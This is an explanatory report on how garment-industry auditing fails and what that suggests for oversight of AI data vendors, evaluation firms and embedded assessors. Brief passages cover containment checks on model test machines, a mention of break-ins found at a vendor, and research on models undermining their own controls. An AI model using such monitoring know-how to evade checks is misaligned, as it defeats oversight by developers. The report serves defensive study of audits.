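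Between October 2013 and May 2014, suppliers sent 36.4 percent of 32,477 orders to unapproved factories. That average is misleading because suppliers differed so much. Of the 226 that received orders, 128 never did this, 72 sometimes did and 26 always did. The 26 handled few orders, and about four-fifths of the diverted orders came from the suppliers that sometimes did it. These are the suppliers a buyer has some chance of influencing.

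The strongest predictor was whether the factory had diverted its previous order. If it had, it was 31 percentage points more likely to divert the next. Caro and colleagues suggest that factories use subcontractors when they have too much work, and that consecutive orders usually arrive during the same backlog. A factory may also decide whether to divert several similar orders at once. Price had a smaller effect. When the buyer paid 25 percent less than the factory's usual price for that type of garment, the risk of diversion rose by about 3 points. Orders for major brands were about 8 points less likely to be diverted. Orders with longer deadlines were at greater risk, although short deadlines are a common explanation for hidden subcontracting. Caro and colleagues think this is because orders with longer deadlines tend to be for plain clothes, which a small informal workshop can sew.

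Buyers could have predicted much of this. A simple statistical model that combined each factory's history with details of the order correctly predicted whether the factory would divert it for more than 82 percent of later orders. Without the factory's history, the model was right for 51 to 67 percent, only a few points better than assuming that no factory diverts orders. A brand that buys through a middleman therefore can't easily claim that it couldn't have known, although the middleman would have had to share what its own inspectors knew.

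The data come from a single middleman in the months after Rana Plaza, when factories were under unusual scrutiny, so the 36 percent can't be generalized to the whole industry. The study measured how often orders went to factories the buyer hadn't approved, and some of those factories may have been safe. If AI work is similar, a developer would learn more from a data vendor's workload and past conduct than from the details of a particular batch. This is an inference from sewing to data labeling, which a developer could test by asking its vendors to report where each batch went.

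### The odds along a chain

In the invented example of the medical ratings, a rule crosses three links to reach the recruitment platform. If each company passes the rule on with probability 0.9, it reaches the platform with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If the platform also has to explain the rule to the freelance nurse, the probability that it reaches the nurse is about 66 percent. The 0.9 is only illustrative and may be too high, given how rarely buyers enforce the secondary role. At 0.7, the rule would reach the platform only about 34 percent of the time.

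Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links fail independently, which is doubtful even within one chain. If a developer pays a vendor too little, the vendor may underpay the outsourcing company in turn, and then both have a reason to skip the same expensive rule.

The assumption fails more seriously when several buyers share a supplier. Suppose four developers each send the same rule down three links, with the same 0.9 at each link. They could use separate chains, or they could each have a separate contract with the same data vendor and share the two links below it.

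| | Four separate chains | One shared vendor and its subcontractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a given developer's rule gets lost | 27% | 27% |
| Chance that at least one developer's rule gets lost | 72% | 47% |
| Chance that all four rules get lost | 0.5% | 19% |

When four developers share a vendor, it is less likely that any of their rules gets lost, but about 35 times as likely that all four do. Each developer's own odds of losing its rule don't change, so it has little reason of its own to avoid a vendor that its competitors use. Everyone else has more reason to worry, because a fault that reaches all the leading models at once leaves no unaffected model to fall back on or compare them with. Irregular, which worked for four developers, was a shared supplier of this kind. Sharing can also help, because if one demanding customer gets the vendor to improve its practice for all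 its work, the other three benefit without asking.

### What each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along its own supply chain. Neumann and Singh explain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that a company can generally see and control only the parts it manages itself. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, standing instructions that a company adds to a model before anyone uses it. Several companies in a chain may each add some, and each can see only its own, even though the model's answers depend on all of them.

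These works are mostly about finished AI systems, in which a model passes from its developer to the firms that build on it. Outsourced work goes the other way, to the developer, but the problem is much the same. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach other companies. A company may keep it confidential, the company may not realize it has created the risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' work is combined. A contract can address the first by requiring disclosure, but it helps much less with the other two, because a supplier can't report what it hasn't noticed. Someone has to test the parts together, and Neumann and Singh argue that current audits mostly fail to do this, because they examine either the model alone or the finished system from outside.

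Maps of the industry reveal little about the lower tiers. More than half of the organizations that Cen and colleagues mapped appear only once or twice in their data. Companies tend to announce partnerships with OpenAI, but a data vendor has no reason to announce that it has subcontracted part of a job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies in AI supply chains often document little of what they depend on. If so, a developer that asks its vendor for a full list of subcontractors and software may find that none exists.

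### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a data vendor in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026 it suffered a security breach that began two steps down its supply chain.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained the login details of a LiteLLM maintainer. LiteLLM is an open-source library that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. In late March, the group used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public site where programmers download such code. The versions were available for roughly 40 minutes and were built to collect passwords and access keys from any computer that ran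 them and send them to the attackers.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack and said outside investigators were at work. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. The Next Web attributes the four-terabyte figure to Mercor's own findings, but Nolan attributes it to Lapsus$, which had an obvious interest in exaggerating it. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. By early April, no one had confirmed that the hackers obtained developers' instructions for selecting and labeling data, which developers would most want to protect.

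The customers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which both relied on WIRED's reporting. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment. A lawsuit filed on April 1 alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft, and within three weeks Mercor faced at least seven class actions (Bindley, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, 2026).

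A flow-down clause is a poor defense against this type of attack, because anyone can download an open-source library without signing a subcontract. LiteLLM did have security certifications, obtained through a startup called Delve, according to Infinity Compliance. A better defense is a rule about how the vendor itself handles outside code. A vendor that waits a few days before installing any new version, for instance, would have avoided one that was online for less than an hour. The buyer can check that the vendor follows such a rule without having to find or persuade anyone further down the supply chain. Waiting would also delay urgent repairs, so the rule needs an exception for them.

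The breach also illustrates the risk of sharing a supplier. Competing developers guard their training methods closely, but several had given some of that knowledge to the same vendor. A developer whose own security was excellent could still have lost its secrets along with its competitors'.

### Annotators who use a chatbot

A worker at the end of the chain can also subcontract by secretly having a language model do the task, much as a factory might send an order to an unapproved workshop. The buyer then doesn't get the human work it paid for, and its confidential material may have gone to a company it never approved. OpenAI's supplier code forbids hiding whether people or machines made the data, but an annotator three tiers down may never have seen the code.

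The practice spread soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their text, and trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and people often use chatbots to summarize text, so the estimate doesn't apply to all annotation.

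A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at about 30 percent when workers had no instructions about using a model. Asking them not to use one, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. More recently, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people who take part in online studies for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34 percent said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. These people were answering surveys rather than labeling data for a developer, and some may not have wanted to admit using a model. None of these figures describes the doctors and lawyers whom vendors now recruit. Experts earn more and have more to lose if a vendor catches them, but today's models can also do much more of their work.

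In the follow-up, many workers changed their behavior when someone asked them to and pasting became harder, which shows that it matters whether a rule reaches the person doing the task. The follow-up also supports Caro and colleagues' caution that unapproved work isn't necessarily bad. The summaries that workers made with a model were good, though they resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use a model, the summaries contained fewer of the essential terms. Secret use of a model may do little harm to a buyer that only wants accurate summaries. It does more harm when the buyer wants to know what people think of a model's answers, because the ratings may reflect another model's preferences. If the annotator used the buyer's own chatbot, the buyer could end up paying for its model's ratings of its own answers.

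## What an audit visit sees and what suppliers hide

A buyer usually checks whether a supplier follows its rules by sending someone to visit. The supplier often learns the date of a social audit in advance. Auditors spend a day or a few days touring the site, reviewing records and conducting interviews. They then write a report, and the supplier agrees to a plan to correct any problems they found. Some suppliers have found ways to deceive auditors at each of these stages.

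Many of the details come from two investigations. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, 23 representatives of suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers, and on 50 audit reports from one European brand. *Hidden Harm* (2021), by the New York nonprofit Transparentem, draws on interviews with workers at nearly 20 clothing factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Transparentem interviewed the workers away from work and without their employers' knowledge.

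Neither group used a random sample. Human Rights Watch relied on auditors who were willing to discuss auditing's faults, and Transparentem was already investigating labor abuse at the places it describes. Transparentem had no standard questions about audits, and the subject often came up without prompting. The interviews are good evidence of how deception works, but not of how common it is. Transparentem rarely found the same trick at every factory it investigated in a country.

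### Notice and time on site

An audit can be announced, semi-announced (the factory knows the period but not the day) or unannounced. Notice gives managers time to prepare. *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* cites a worker in Honduras who said that managers announce an audit over the loudspeaker a week or two ahead and hand out a script of answers. A worker in Ethiopia said that soap appears at the sinks on the day of the visit and that managers collect it afterward.

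Factories also hide people. At almost every site Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young employees during audits or told them to stay away. In *Uncovering Audit Deception*, Broach (2022), a Transparentem analyst, describes a 14-year-old at an Indian spinning mill whom managers locked in a room with other teenagers until the auditors had left. Young workers at a factory in Myanmar waited under container trucks parked in the street. Another young worker in Myanmar said her manager put her on night shifts because auditors came during the day, so an unannounced daytime visit would have missed her too.

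After Transparentem shared its findings, buyers ordered new audits of all the factories it had investigated in Myanmar. Auditors found no one under 18 working at any of them, although one company said that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. The factories may have let the young workers go or hidden them again, and another audit of the same kind can't show which.

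The industry measures time on site in auditor days, so two auditors who spend two days at a factory use four. One widely used audit program allows one to five auditor days, with five for factories of more than 2,000 people. In a factory of 2,000, five eight-hour days would give auditors 1.2 minutes per worker if they did nothing but talk to workers. One auditor told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said such investigations are rare and usually follow a front-page story or the threat of an American import ban.

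### Records

Auditors read time cards, pay slips and proof of age, all of which a factory can forge. Factories usually keep two sets of books, one for running the business and one for auditors, and in China they can buy the second set. For *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents*, a South China Morning Post reporter posed as a factory owner. A consultant in Shanghai guaranteed that the factory would pass if the owner would "keep the troublemakers out of the factory on inspection day". Some consultants had software that produced records for a full staff of seemingly legitimate workers in 90 seconds.

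In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, Kuruvilla (2021), a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, and his colleague Ning Li examine this trade through the advertisements of 15 consulting firms in Guangdong and the work logs that one consultant posted online over eight years. The consultants' services included coaching workers, supplying someone to play the factory manager and renting a better-looking factory for the day. Kuruvilla told Bennett and colleagues that the consultants also give factories useful tips, so not all of their work is fraud.

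Sometimes the forgery deceives the factory too. In India, Transparentem found evidence that outsiders had altered the birth dates on young workers' identity cards, most likely to deceive the mills that hired them or to let the mills ignore the workers' ages. Nepali workers bound for Malaysia said their recruitment agency gave them receipts for 10,000 rupees, the legal limit on fees, although they had paid at least nine times as much. An auditor who compares these receipts with the factory's files will find that they match.

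Better rules can also make suppliers better at hiding violations. Two Indonesian workers at one Malaysian factory said their pay slips listed deductions for recruitment debts until an audit, after which workers had to pay the agents directly. The factory denied making deductions, though it later reimbursed the two workers for some of their fees.

### Interviews with workers

Auditors interview workers to learn what the records hide, but most interviews take place inside the factory, where managers can see who goes in. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands cited by Human Rights Watch, only 10 percent reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory. A freelance auditor who works in Thailand and Myanmar said that workers tell him they do no overtime, so he asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday, which can show whether they were working that day.

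Workers have their own reasons to lie. One in Myanmar told Transparentem that workers lie because the factory would lose its orders if it failed an audit. A worker who reports a violation may put everyone on the line out of work, including themselves, for an uncertain benefit. Some workers risk more than their jobs. The Jamestown Foundation's *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen's Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* criticizes auditors for interviewing people over a live video link that the Chinese state could watch, without protecting their identities. The auditors did not ask general staff about forced labor.

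Interviews by outside investigators can also conflict. At a factory in Malaysia, workers told Transparentem that staff kept their passports in guarded lockers and gave them keys that most could not use freely. A few said the keys were there to fool auditors. The manufacturer denied this, and a local organization hired by one of its buyers found no deception and reported that some workers preferred to leave their passports in the lockers. Several of the workers Transparentem interviewed said they had got their passports back for travel. Workers may have spoken more openly to Transparentem because it met them away from the factory, but this case is less clear than the locked room in India.

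### The report and the corrective plan

The auditor reports to whoever paid for the audit, and clients sometimes press for a milder report. Even after an honest report, the supplier still has to fix the problems and somebody has to confirm that it did.

A factory can also fake evidence that it has fixed a problem. Two workers at another Malaysian factory said managers had many workers sign a statement that the company had reimbursed their recruitment fees, when it had not. About a year later, on the day before an audit, managers coached them to repeat the false claim. The workers eventually received the money, but an auditor who relied on the signed statements would have closed the finding at least a year too early.

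Fixing problems also costs money that buyers may not want to spend. Transparentem contacted 46 brands about recruitment fees at eight Malaysian factories. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money toward repaying the workers. Nate Herman of the American Apparel and Footwear Association, a trade group, told Bennett and colleagues that the same issues "kept coming up again and again" in audit results despite corrective plans.

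### How many audits are unreliable

The best-known figure on audit deception comes from Kuruvilla and his colleagues, who obtained the results of 40,458 audits over seven years from an auditing company. About 45 percent were based on unreliable information. Broach and others describe these audits as based on "unreliable or falsified information", which readers could easily mistake for a claim that all of them were fraudulent.

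Kuruvilla and Li used the auditing company's own process for classifying the information suppliers had provided, and did not go back to the factories to check it. Their "unreliable" category includes both information that auditors clearly sensed was false and information that they only had doubts about. The 45 percent is therefore the share of audits in which auditors had some reason for suspicion, and nobody knows how many of those audits involved fraud.

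The true share of deceptive audits could be higher or lower, because an honest factory with chaotic time cards may have ended up in the unreliable group, while a factory that fooled its auditors completely would count as reliable. According to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, the unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the others. This suggests that the suspicions were often right, since carelessness alone would not consistently make a factory look better.

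The average also depends heavily on two countries. China and India accounted for 31,652 of the audits, and more than half of those were unreliable. Given that average, the share among the remaining 8,806 must have been below 30 percent. For clothing factories across 12 countries, Bennett and colleagues report 41 percent.

Transparentem cites two other figures. The Fair Labor Association found fake wage records at 40 percent of the suppliers it audited in 2010. That is close to Kuruvilla's result and is firmer evidence, because the records were found to be fake rather than only doubted. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 percent described meeting workers who seemed to have rehearsed their answers. But that is a share of auditors rather than audits, so it includes any auditor who saw this even once in hundreds of inspections.

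### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Auditors had visited both factory sites where the worst disasters of this period occurred. In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, after a local firm inspected it on RINA's behalf. SA8000 covers health and safety, including fire protection, as well as wages, hours and child labor, so the auditors' job included checking the escape routes. Yet workers died behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't explain why people couldn't get out. The factory could have unlocked its doors for the inspection, but it probably couldn't have removed the window bars for a day. Deception by the supplier therefore probably doesn't fully explain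 the certification, and the auditors probably missed or accepted something they could see.

The collapse of Rana Plaza in April 2013 was a different kind of failure. The eight-story building housed several clothing factories. In 2012 the German company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a program used mainly by European retailers. The audit covered working conditions and ordinary workplace safety but did not include an engineer's assessment of the building's structure, as both the initiative and TÜV Rheinland pointed out after the collapse. An auditor could therefore have done everything the program required, without being deceived, and still missed the danger.

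The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organization in Berlin, later complained that the audit report had nevertheless described the building's construction as good. If so, a buyer would have been reassured by a remark for which the auditor had no engineering basis. Judging the building required a structural engineer, so a longer visit by the same people would not have helped. The safety program that brands and unions set up after the collapse sent engineers.

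### What auditors say they can find

Some auditing firms answer their critics by saying that audits find visible hazards better than hidden abuses. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, acknowledged in 2019 that social audits are not meant to detect sensitive abuses such as harassment or forced labor.

ELEVATE's own data support what it says about hidden abuses. In its phone surveys of workers, 30 percent of respondents in Bangladesh said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a category that also includes verbal and physical abuse, at a rate of 0.18 percent. In India, 28 percent of surveyed workers reported experiencing sexual harassment, while 0.8 percent of audits found inhumane treatment. The Indian audit figure is a share of audits rather than workers, which should make it higher, because a single case is enough for a finding against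 a whole factory. Differences between the surveyed and audited factories may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

The evidence on visible hazards is more mixed. Kuruvilla and colleagues counted violations only in the more than 20,000 audits they considered reliable. Toward the end of the period, these audits recorded an average of about five health and safety violations each, compared with fewer than 0.1 for forced labor. Auditors do find many hazards, but safety checklists are long, and the number of hazards found is not a measure of how many were missed.

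Auditors can also see only the hazards that are present during the visit. An auditor with decades of experience told Human Rights Watch that consultants have factories clear blocked exits and unlock certain doors during the audit. Auditors should therefore be most reliable on hazards that are hard to fix for a day, such as a missing staircase, and less reliable on those that are easy to clear, such as boxes blocking an exit.

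### A visit to a data vendor

The next two visits are hypothetical, and the conclusions about AI suppliers are inferences from factory audits. Suppose the developer that ordered the medical ratings sends two auditors to the outsourcing company in Manila for two days. The developer's rules forbid raters from pasting its material into outside chatbots or passing work to people it has not approved. They also require breaks after disturbing material and a second review of every rating.

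A supplier with two weeks' notice of an audit could put phones in lockers, block chatbot sites on the office network, place a counselor in a quiet room and have reviewers spend a full minute on each item, all just for the two days of the visit. Auditors at the office would also miss the freelance nurses who work from home, without the supplier having to hide them. A wall chart showing excellent accuracy proves little, because the results may be fake. *3 Common Ways Factories Try to Cheat Inspectors/Auditors*, a post on a quality consultant's blog, gives a first-hand account of charts that a factory had already filled in with fake results for the following week, up to the day of the audit.

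Auditors would learn more by comparing the hours the work should have taken with the hours on the payroll. If the company delivered 25,000 ratings in a month and each should take four minutes, the work should have taken about 1,670 hours. If the payroll shows only 900, either the raters worked almost twice as fast as planned, perhaps with a chatbot, or people who are not on the payroll did some of the work. The auditors can't tell which from these figures alone, but the company can't hide the discrepancy by preparing the office for their visit.

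The most useful records are those the supplier does not control. If raters work in the developer's own software, the developer can see how long they spend on each item and notice when a rater habitually clicks "agree" after four seconds. A log that the supplier exports from its own system is much weaker evidence, like a factory's time cards, which software can fake in 90 seconds. Digital records are hard to forge only when someone other than the supplier keeps them or they have to match records kept by someone else.

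### A visit to an evaluation vendor

At a testing firm, the auditors most want to know whether the test machines are isolated. An engineer shows them a machine, tries to open an outside web page and fails. This test is better evidence than a written policy, but the firm may keep that machine for visitors, much as some Chinese factories rent a better building to show auditors. Even an honest firm may change the settings the following week. An auditor who watches staff respond to an alert still doesn't learn whether anyone is at that desk at night.

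The records should be better here than at most factories, because when the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer has its own copy of what the model wrote and what the test machine sent back. Anthropic found the 2026 break-ins in its own records, without visiting Irregular. If the vendor rents its machines from a cloud company, that company may also have logs of outside connections and changes to settings. An auditor should get these logs directly from the cloud company, because the vendor could edit a copy. The vendor may have left logging switched off, so an auditor should treat missing weeks of logs as a finding.

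| Practice | How a supplier could stage it for a day | Record that is hard to forge | What the record can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters do not use outside chatbots | Block the sites during the visit | Typing and pasting, recorded by the developer's software | A chatbot on the rater's own phone |
| A second person reviews every rating | Have reviewers slow down | Time spent on each item, recorded by the developer's software | A reviewer who waits and then clicks "agree" |
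| Only approved people do the work | Present only the approved staff | Logins held by the developer, compared with bank payments | People who share an account |
| Test machines are isolated | Show a different machine, or change the settings | The developer's transcripts and the cloud company's connection logs | An open connection that the model never used, if logging was off |
| Raters can refuse disturbing material | Coach the raters | None | Whether a rater who refuses gets less work later |

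Logs help least with the last practice, because even a complete record of refusals would not show who was afraid to refuse. Auditors would have to ask the raters, preferably where their managers can't listen. This may be easier with people who work from home than with factory workers, if the auditors use payment records to choose whom to call and don't let the vendor pick.

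## How the auditor's pay and position change the findings

An auditor who finds a violation still has to report it, but in many kinds of auditing the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for strictness risks losing clients to a more lenient competitor. The firm never has to ask for a false report, because it can hire someone else next year. The auditor can also save money by skipping measurements that a satisfied client won't ask about.

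Reputation pushes auditors the other way, toward honesty, because a report from an auditor nobody trusts is worth little. To find out which pressure is stronger, researchers need to know what an honest auditor would have found, but in most factories nobody repeats the inspection. Pollution is easier to study because a second team can measure emissions from the same chimney.

### The Gujarat trial

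*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its license for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

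In 2009 the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

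Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found only 41 percent within it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. If plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, so the auditors had evidently made up numbers that looked compliant without looking too good.

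Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of the repeat readings complied with the limits, while the auditors reported compliance in about 85 percent of theirs. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by roughly 80 percent, but auditors working under them still reported suspiciously many soot readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

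About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

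A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect on emissions. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell by about half, although they had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

### Which part of the reform worked

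The trial tested the reform as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. It does provide some evidence on the bonus. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so this comparison is not randomized and assumes that nothing else changed for that group at that moment.

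The evidence on repeat checks is more tentative. Late in the trial, auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized that checks could happen there too. The trial provides no separate evidence on random assignment and central payment, so it can't show whether who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays.

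Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks could keep the extra money and carry on as before. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being lenient, even when their work is checked. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. This argument is plausible, but the trial did not test it. A buyer that copies only one part, for instance by paying the auditor directly, can't count on an 80 percent reduction in false reports.

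Even if only a fifth of the readings are repeated, an auditor who invents several will probably have at least one of them repeated. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a repeat, the probability is 67 percent for five invented readings and 89 percent for ten. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. The bonus formula therefore averaged the differences over many readings.

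The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent to pollute less, and its benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They observed the reform for only two years and warned that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Patterns in 17,000 supplier audits

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. Social auditing is a partial exception, because buyers pay for some audits and suppliers pay for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Audit teams reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, when a team member had audited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training,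 and when all its members were men.

These patterns are associations, because nobody assigned the auditors at random or repeated their inspections. A short list of violations can mean a weak audit or a good factory. Each pattern has at least one explanation unrelated to the auditor's judgment.

| Audits that reported fewer violations | How the auditor might be the cause | What else might explain it |
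| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier paid | The auditor fears losing the client | Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have less to hide |
| A team member had been there before | The auditor looks for the same problems again or has become friendly with the managers | The factory fixed what the earlier audit found |
| The team had less experience or training | The auditors miss signs of hidden violations, such as child workers kept away for the day | The auditing company sends its best people to the worst factories |
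| The team was all male | Women may tell male auditors less about harassment | Places with few female auditors may have different kinds of factories |

The payment pattern has the most support from other research. It matches the Gujarat trial and earlier studies cited by Short and colleagues, which found that auditors are more lenient when the client pays them, when they face more competition, and when they can sell the client other services. The experience pattern is harder to interpret because a longer list of violations does not always mean a better audit. Research on government inspectors suggests that new inspectors tend to cite everything, while experienced ones may overlook minor violations they consider harmless.

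Even so, a buyer could easily act on these findings. It could itself pay for the audit, send at least one new person each time and include women on the team. These steps would do little harm if the associations turned out to have other causes.

### Whether buyers want better audits

LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, doubt that such improvements address the real problem. They interviewed people in the industry and focused on factories in China that make consumer goods. They argue that the brands and retailers that commission audits shape them in ways that make problems hard to find. Private auditors can't make a manager open a locked door or protect a worker who speaks up, and their results stay confidential to the client. State inspectors can be corrupt too, but they have more formal power, and their findings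 are often public.

An audit that fails the workers can still help the brand by reassuring investors, protecting the brand's reputation, and making private oversight look like an adequate substitute for public regulation. Some laws add to this effect. California, for example, requires large companies to disclose what they do about slavery in their supply chains, including details of their audits. LeBaron and colleagues criticize research on improving audits, including work by Short and colleagues, for neglecting the question of whom audits are effective for.

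The Gujarat trial is the best reply to them. The same audit firms that had misreported pollution reported it much more truthfully under different rules, so an audit with a conflict of interest can be repaired. But the trial also fits their argument in one respect, because the reform needed somebody with authority over both the plants and the auditors to want accurate reports. The state regulator backed the reform, and the researchers raised the money for it. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement thrown out, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. A brand that does not want accurate reports has no reason to adopt the same rules.

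LeBaron and colleagues are probably right about some subjects and too sweeping about others. A brand has some interest in knowing about locked exits, because its reputation suffers if a factory burns down with the brand's labels inside. It has less interest in knowing about unpaid overtime, which may keep its prices low. If buyers behave this way, they will pay for honest audits mainly where a violation would hurt them.

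We can infer from the same reasoning that AI developers will want to know about some supplier failures more than others. A developer that trains on mislabeled data gets a worse model, so it has good reason to pay for a strict check of the labels. It gains much less from learning that raters don't get their breaks. Its interest in checking containment falls somewhere in between, because a break-in mostly harms others but embarrasses the developer if it becomes public.

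### Assessors inside AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. The developer is now in the position of the factory, as the company being assessed. It still chooses its assessors, but money is often not the main source of pressure on them. METR and the nonprofit Transluce, for instance, take no payment for the work described below, but they depend on the developer for access and cannot do the work without it.

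METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports from outside. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of its report, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal August risk report. A reviewer in this position can judge whether an argument holds together but has to take many of the facts on trust. METR still found weaknesses, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

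On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, described the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.

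OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the program OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.

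| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal August report | An assessment of the report's argument |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Its own findings, minus redactions in set categories, and its opinion of the redactions |
| Transluce inside OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety documents | Findings on released models only, minus redactions of non-public information, and a list of the access OpenAI refused |
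| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, with six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, within agreed limits | Public reports, including an account of those limits |

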